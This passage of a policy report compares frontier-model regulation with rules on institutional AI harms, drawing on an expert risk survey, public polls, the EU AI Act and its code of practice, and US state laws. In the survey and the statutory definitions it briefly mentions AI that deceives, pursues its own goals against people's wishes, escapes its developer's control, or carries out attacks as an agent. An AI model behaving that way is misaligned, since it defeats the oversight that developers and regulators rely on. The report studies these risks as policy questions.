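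| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
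| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A frontier law would mainly address the top three, while the other two are closer to the concerns of institutions-first advocates. The average severity scores of all five fall within 0.05 points of each other. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but with large uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power, so the panel's estimates give little reason to rank one above the other.

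With pragmatic mitigations, the only risks estimated above 10% are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert said concentration of power is hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical safeguards can't change that. The estimate for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes fell from about 17% to 9%.

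Saeri and colleagues also let every expert, regardless of specialty, choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). By this measure, three of the top five concerns are institutional.

The order depends partly on how the list divides the risks. If disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both. That could put it first. But one could equally combine weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities, which the researchers say overlap, and between 26.8% and 48.4% would have chosen that category.

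The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Their answers support placing some duties on developers even for institutional harms, but the experts judged who should and could act, not which laws would work.

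### What the ranking cannot show

The percentages are opinions from people who study AI risk, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only familiar risks, so the ranking compares scores from different groups. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition that required hundreds of millions of deaths.

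The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask about the combined chance and one disaster could fall into several categories.

A reader of *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), which announced the results, also objected that the survey didn't collect estimates of how likely the same disasters would be from all causes, so it can't show how much AI adds to the risk. War or a financial crisis could also cost $100 billion, and an expert might blame AI for either because so much of the economy now uses it.

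For a legislator, the biggest gap is that nobody asked the experts what any mitigation would cost. The panel does give rough figures for two other quantities in the earlier worked example, the probability and size of each harm. Comparing the scenarios also gives some idea of how much risk a law could remove. With mitigations, the panel's estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competition between developers and by about 40% for concentration of power, though experts may have imagined different mitigations. They also answered before the 2026 attacks by AI agents, which could have changed their views.

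### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics object even to discussing catastrophe because they think it distracts from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

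Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

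Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about humanity's survival raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

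One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop. But the third experiment included only Americans, so it couldn't show whether the earlier result came from the British participants.

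Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation, though years of such coverage might have a different effect. Applying the result to lawmaking is a larger problem, because a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between subjects, whereas a person can worry more about everything at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

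### Who gets the staff and the meetings

The clearest example of a public body narrowing its work is Britain's AI Safety Institute. When Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle.

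Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a statement titled *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying the same. This claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was deeply concerned (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025).

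The institute's new remit covered present harms as well as possible catastrophes. Kyle asked it to work on fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Bias lost its place to security and crime as well as to fears about future AI. The institute also continued some work on society, including the 2026 experiments on political persuasion. Without figures for staff or spending by subject, an outsider can't tell how much work on bias the change ended.

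The American government made a similar change four months later. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The new centre was also part of a move towards deregulation, which neither frontier-first nor institutions-first advocates wanted.

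International summits also moved away from the Bletchley agenda. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety, although 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from frontier models. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and its themes included work, culture and AI in the public interest. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised the programme around people, planet and progress.

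If protecting institutions and constraining frontier models mainly competed for attention, institutional harms should have received more of it whenever catastrophic risks received less. The Paris summit partly fits that prediction, because it gave more room to workers and the public interest. But governments also used these summits to promote investment and adoption, so discussion of economic growth could take time from both aims.

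A count of laws by type of harm would be a better test than a few prominent examples. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how well they cover the same 24 risks that the Delphi panel rated. A document needs several clear sentences about a risk to count as covering it well. These scores can show which risks lawmakers have ignored, but a voluntary standard with no staff to enforce it could score as highly as a law with a hundred inspectors. Testing whether work on one harm takes resources from work on another would require figures on budgets and working hours, which governments rarely publish by type of harm.

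### How fast is too fast?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, though the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and date | Who answered | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Adults | US companies should slow or stop AI development | 55% |
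| Fox News, 23–26 January | Registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Adults | Companies should slow or stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac polls taken less than two weeks apart both asked what companies should do, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a delay that would last only until a safety evaluation, which sounds more reasonable than an open-ended one. New disclosures by OpenAI in late September may also have alarmed people. The wording had an especially large effect on support for stopping altogether, which was 12% in the CBS News poll and 30% in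 Quinnipiac's.

The answer options also matter. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, with another 16% choosing "not sure". AP-NORC's published results include no "not sure" group, and more of its respondents called the pace about right (27%, compared with Pew's 19%).

Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on the pace of AI. In early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). By October, after Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, the figures were 82% and 59%. But the October poll covered only registered voters, which could explain some of the change.

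None of these questions shows which aim voters would put first. Someone could want AI to slow down because of deepfakes, lost jobs, electricity bills or the risk of extinction.

### Which harms worry people most

According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Fewer saw a high risk of rising economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%).

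Extinction came last of these five, but a third of the public still considered it a high risk. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The poll did not define "high risk", so some people may have meant that extinction was likely and others that even a small chance was too high.

People can also prioritize a danger they consider unlikely. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

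CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that more people worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own, although most worry about both. An August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% feared AI could be used to sow political chaos and 71% feared permanent job losses, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. That ranks a threat to institutions slightly above job losses, but "political chaos" could cover anything from a fake video to a riot.

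Job losses rank near the top of the public's concerns about AI whenever pollsters ask about them. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). The two draft bills, one on testing frontier models and the other on AI in elections, courts and benefits, would do little to protect jobs. A politician who followed the polls might therefore start with a law on employment.

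Strong public concern also doesn't guarantee a law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that nearly two-thirds of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about major global problems, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. He estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voter backlash in November.

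These polls let people call every harm serious, so legislators can't use them to learn what voters would give up. A pollster could instead ask people to divide 100 government inspectors among frontier laboratories, fake election content, benefits software and workplaces, so that even someone who had called all four very important would have to choose how many each should get.

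## How the European Union's law pursues both aims

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers most of what the two draft bills would do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating the Act, and they added a second set of rules for the models themselves. The Act does not rank the two aims. But experts later had to decide which risks developers must always assess, and legislators had to decide which rules could wait.

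### The rules on uses

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI outright. Those listed in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) include social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, inferring the emotions of workers or students, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. Police may not use live facial recognition in public except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

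The Act permits *high-risk systems* under certain conditions. Its Annex III lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration, essential services, justice and elections. It covers software that helps public bodies decide who receives benefits, software that helps judges interpret facts and law, and systems meant to influence how people vote. A tool that only plans a campaign's leaflet routes is exempt, because voters never see its output.

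Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, design the system so that a person can oversee it, show that it meets the Act's requirements (a *conformity assessment*), and usually register it in an EU database. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

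This is much of what institutions-first advocates ask for, but the Act's definition of AI leaves out simple software. To count as AI, a system must infer how to produce its output, and one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. So the Act probably would not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

### The rules on models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces these four additional duties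 to Article 55.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. A moderately capable model with a huge number of users could therefore qualify.

The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models is also €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for a banned use. Legislators therefore set a heavier fine for a practice like social scoring than for failing to control a frontier model. But the Commission can take a model off the European market, which could cost its developer more than either fine.

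### Which risks count as systemic

Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk covers both aims. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that others build on a model.

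The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The experts' first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy to an appendix of risks that developers could choose to consider. The drafters said these risks were "better addressed" by other laws and by the Act's own chapters on AI systems, as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

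Eight people who had negotiated the Act objected within weeks. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) told the Commission that a voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention". They argued that the drafters had confused which developers have extra duties with which risks those developers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether its developer has extra duties. In their view, a developer with those duties must assess every systemic risk from the model, including risks to rights and democracy.

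The text partly supports each side. The phrase about advanced capabilities is part of the definition of the risk, so the drafters had a reason to apply it there. But the same definition covers effects on fundamental rights, and a recital lists harm to democratic processes, discrimination and disinformation as examples. The negotiators were clearly right that such harms can be systemic. Their argument that a covered model's risks need no further narrowing was weaker.

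In CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), 16 organisations and individuals challenged the practical arguments for the change. One argument was that companies would find the code easier to follow if it resembled their existing safety frameworks. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks neglected human rights, so a code modelled on them would too. Another argument was that harm to rights arises in finished products, which their makers can check. They replied that such harm also depends on how a developer trains and adjusts the model, and warned that product makers might not receive information about a risk the developer had chosen not to assess.

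Some critics also suspected political motives. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had increased their lobbying, and that the lawmakers feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with political pressure but does not show that it caused the change.

The final code, from July 2025, was a compromise. The experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, both familiar from earlier parts of the frontier debate. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, restored a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights and society. But they named only four risks that every signatory must always assess:

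- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among important decision-makers

The last of these could directly harm democratic institutions, while the others are the usual concerns of a frontier law.

### What a developer must do about each kind of risk

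For a listed risk, a developer that follows the code must:

1. Include the risk in its assessment, whatever it expects to find.
2. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen.
3. Gather outside evidence, test the model with the best available methods, and estimate the harm's probability and severity.
4. Define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and plan safeguards for each level.
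5. Decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Report its findings and reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before release, and monitor the model afterwards.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched early and couldn't find any.

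To find unlisted risks, the developer first compiles a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to democratic processes. The developer then judges whether each risk is systemic, based mainly on whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

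If the developer concludes that the risk is systemic, it continues from step 2, though at step 4 it may use another standard if capability levels don't suit the risk. If it concludes that the risk is not systemic, it describes to the AI Office how it searched, and the code requires no further testing for that risk.

Suppose a model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, and 5,000 employers use software built on it. If older and weaker models have the same bias, the developer could conclude that the bias is not specific to advanced capabilities and do nothing more about it, though the applicants would suffer the same harm either way. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion, but only if it learned about the bias.

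The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models doesn't fully explain the list either. The British persuasion study found that even a small model can be highly persuasive, yet manipulation is one of the four listed risks. The manipulation category also covers only part of the danger to elections. It would probably include a popular assistant deliberately built to favour a candidate, but one that did so by accident would probably be an unlisted risk.

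How easily people can measure a harm also matters. A developer can count the steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack and set a level above its score, but no similar test exists for declining trust in courts. Fry argues that the chance and size of some AI harms cannot be calculated, and that any ranking of risks includes a judgement about whose interests matter. The code partly allows for this by letting developers use other standards for unlisted risks, but a developer has more freedom to dismiss a risk that has no agreed test.

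The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes a "presumption of conformity", which would mean regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

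People harmed by a model have little say in this process. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), anyone may use the AI Office's tool to complain about AI systems the Office supervises, but the tool excludes breaches of the duties that apply to models. Companies that build on a model have their own channel for those complaints, and insiders can report anonymously. The rejected applicants in the example would have to complain about the hiring software, or rely on its maker to complain about the model.

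### Two timetables

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk rules, which had been due to begin on 2 August. The Commission still gained its powers to enforce the rules on models on that date.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
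| Labels for deepfakes and notices that a user is talking to AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Two new bans on sexual material | None | December 2026 |

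Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also cover other systems that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material, if the provider has no adequate safeguards. An image generator that reliably blocks such requests can therefore stay on the market. The bans protect people from serious abuse but do little for courts, elections or public agencies.

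The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The office's staff will therefore have to divide their time between frontier risks and harms from ordinary products.

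### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It began using these powers in late August with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first request to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

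Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other was for detailed summaries of training data and an account of copyright compliance, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. As Mondaq describes them, neither set focused on discrimination or democratic processes, although the safety questions may have touched on manipulation.

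The attacks by AI agents added urgency. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself. This would make it less dependent on evidence that developers choose to share, a problem METR faced when it reviewed Anthropic.

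A request for information is only a preliminary step. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. If he is right, total fines will be a poor measure of how strictly the Commission enforces the Act.

The Commission's powers also have limits that matter for this year's attacks, because a developer comes under these rules by placing its model on the European market. Under the code, signatories should also assess risks during development. But an agent being tested in California could attack a European company even if its developer never offered the model in Europe, and a recall would not stop the test. Amodei's proposed law would do more here, because it would let American regulators block a model's training or internal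 use. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Late standards or a choice of priority?

Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because they were not ready to use. According to the European Union's text, the standards that would show providers how to comply and the national bodies needed to supervise and certify systems were both late, so companies had found compliance harder than expected. Other evidence supports this explanation. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026.

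Late preparation also explains fairly well which rules legislators postponed. These were mainly the rules that depend most on detailed standards and on new authorities in 27 countries. Legislators kept the original bans and let the labelling of deepfakes begin on time, which they would have had little reason to do if they had stopped caring about rights and elections. The rules on models needed one office and a code for a small number of companies, and frontier-first advocates claim this as the practical advantage of their approach.

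But late preparation does not fully explain the delay. The Act called for the code for models by 2 May 2025 and the experts finished it on 10 July, yet the duties on models still began on 2 August. The two cases are not quite equal, because the code was delayed for a much shorter time and the Commission couldn't enforce the duties on models for another year. But the Act also allowed the Commission to write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver. Legislators could have asked it to do so and accepted a shorter delay.

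The Act's treatment of existing systems makes the postponement more serious. Orrick notes that a high-risk Annex III system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it later. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and makes only small changes afterwards may never have to comply, whereas the old timetable would have required it to comply from the start. Benefits software that a public authority uses has to comply by August 2030. Late standards can justify giving companies more time, but they don't explain why software launched during the extra 16 months should get this exemption.

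Other changes suggest that legislators also wanted to reduce the burden on business. The Omnibus weakened a duty to ensure staff understand AI and extended simpler paperwork to more companies. Neither change depended on late technical standards. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* places the law within the EU's wider programme to simplify regulation. For the changes that late standards don't explain, simplification is a better explanation than a decision to prioritise catastrophic risks, for which there is no direct evidence.

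The delay still has much the same effect as a frontier-first policy would. Until December 2027, the Commission can act against a developer that ignores the risk of cyberattacks, while job applicants and benefit claimants must wait for the Act's main protections. The delay also weakens the drafters' reason for making the assessment of risks to rights voluntary in the third draft, because they had relied partly on the chapters that legislators later postponed.

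These people have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. The Commission can also use the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under that law into X over sexual images made with Grok. But neither law requires a company to put its hiring software through the AI Act's conformity assessment before selling it.

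The official explanation will be easier to test in late 2027. If legislators postpone the high-risk rules again even though the standards and national authorities are ready, they will no longer be able to blame late preparation.

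## How American laws divide between the two aims

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Most American AI law comes from the states, which usually deal with frontier models and uses of AI in separate statutes. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a strict frontier bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

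### The veto of SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether a law should apply based on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on a system's actual risks. He objected that SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

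A use-based law would address the complaint that the bill covered too much, since a large model that only drafted emails would be exempt. But it would not address the complaint that the bill covered too little, because a small model could be dangerous before anyone put it to a listed use.

Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he preferred rules on specific, known risks. He said he had signed more than a dozen such bills in the previous 30 days. Several dealt with AI-generated election content, especially deepfakes, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

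### Three frontier laws

California enacted a milder frontier law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive. The burden on developers changed much more, because SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they are doing, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

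The statute defines catastrophic risk with numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
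- escape the control of its developer or user

The law requires developers to plan for these risks before any harm occurs. But the definition leaves out harm that builds up across separate incidents. Ten unrelated cyberattacks costing $200 million each would do $2 billion of damage without any of them reaching the threshold. Disinformation that changed an election result wouldn't count either, because it would destroy no property and need not injure anyone. The law therefore doesn't cover most of the slow damage that worries institutions-first advocates.

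A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a danger.

The weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easier by keeping its commitments vague. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. The fines are also small. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk at most $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of about $600 million in the EU.

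New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its thresholds, but made some parts stricter. The table draws on two law firms' accounts, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
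| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the state can respond to new dangers without passing another law. Legislators dropped requirements for outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

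In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, who checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on frameworks. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework.

None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. They may still affect the whole country, because developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market.

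### Colorado's rules on uses

Colorado began by regulating how AI is used. In 2024 it became the first state with a comprehensive AI statute, which aimed to prevent discrimination by systems involved in decisions such as hiring, lending and public benefits. The statute would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take care to avoid discrimination and to assess the risks. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked for amendments because he thought it was too complex.

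Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Companies lobbied against it, and xAI sued to block it. Holland & Knight (2026) also describe federal opposition and months of legal and political pressure. In May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which begins on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law replaces the duty of care and the risk assessments with rights for people after a decision has gone against them.

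Suppose an employer uses software to rank applicants and rejects an applicant partly because of her score. The employer must have given notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. She can correct wrong personal data, though not the score itself, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a good standard for that reconsideration. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the original evidence, and may not simply accept the software's answer. This would rule out thirty-second reviews, which make a right of appeal worthless. But the employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 2,000 rejected applicants asked for reviews that took 20 minutes each, the employer would need about 670 hours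 of staff time and might argue that this was unreasonable.

The exemptions may matter even more. The law doesn't apply to technology used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a system like the Dutch risk model. It applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", and the definition does not make clear whether that includes a state agency. But its definition of automated technology does not require machine learning, so it could cover simple software like Robodebt's.

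California's attempts to regulate particular uses of AI have had mixed results since 2024. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. He objected that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools, much as he had complained that SB 1047 would regulate basic functions. The same month he signed SB 243, which covers *companion chatbots*, products that people talk to as they would to a friend. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's fines.

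### Do frontier laws pass while rules on uses stall?

Some evidence supports this claim. Three large states enacted laws on frontier models in just over nine months, while Colorado weakened its main law on AI uses before it took effect. In 2026 Colorado legislators also indefinitely postponed three bills to limit police access to potentially identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

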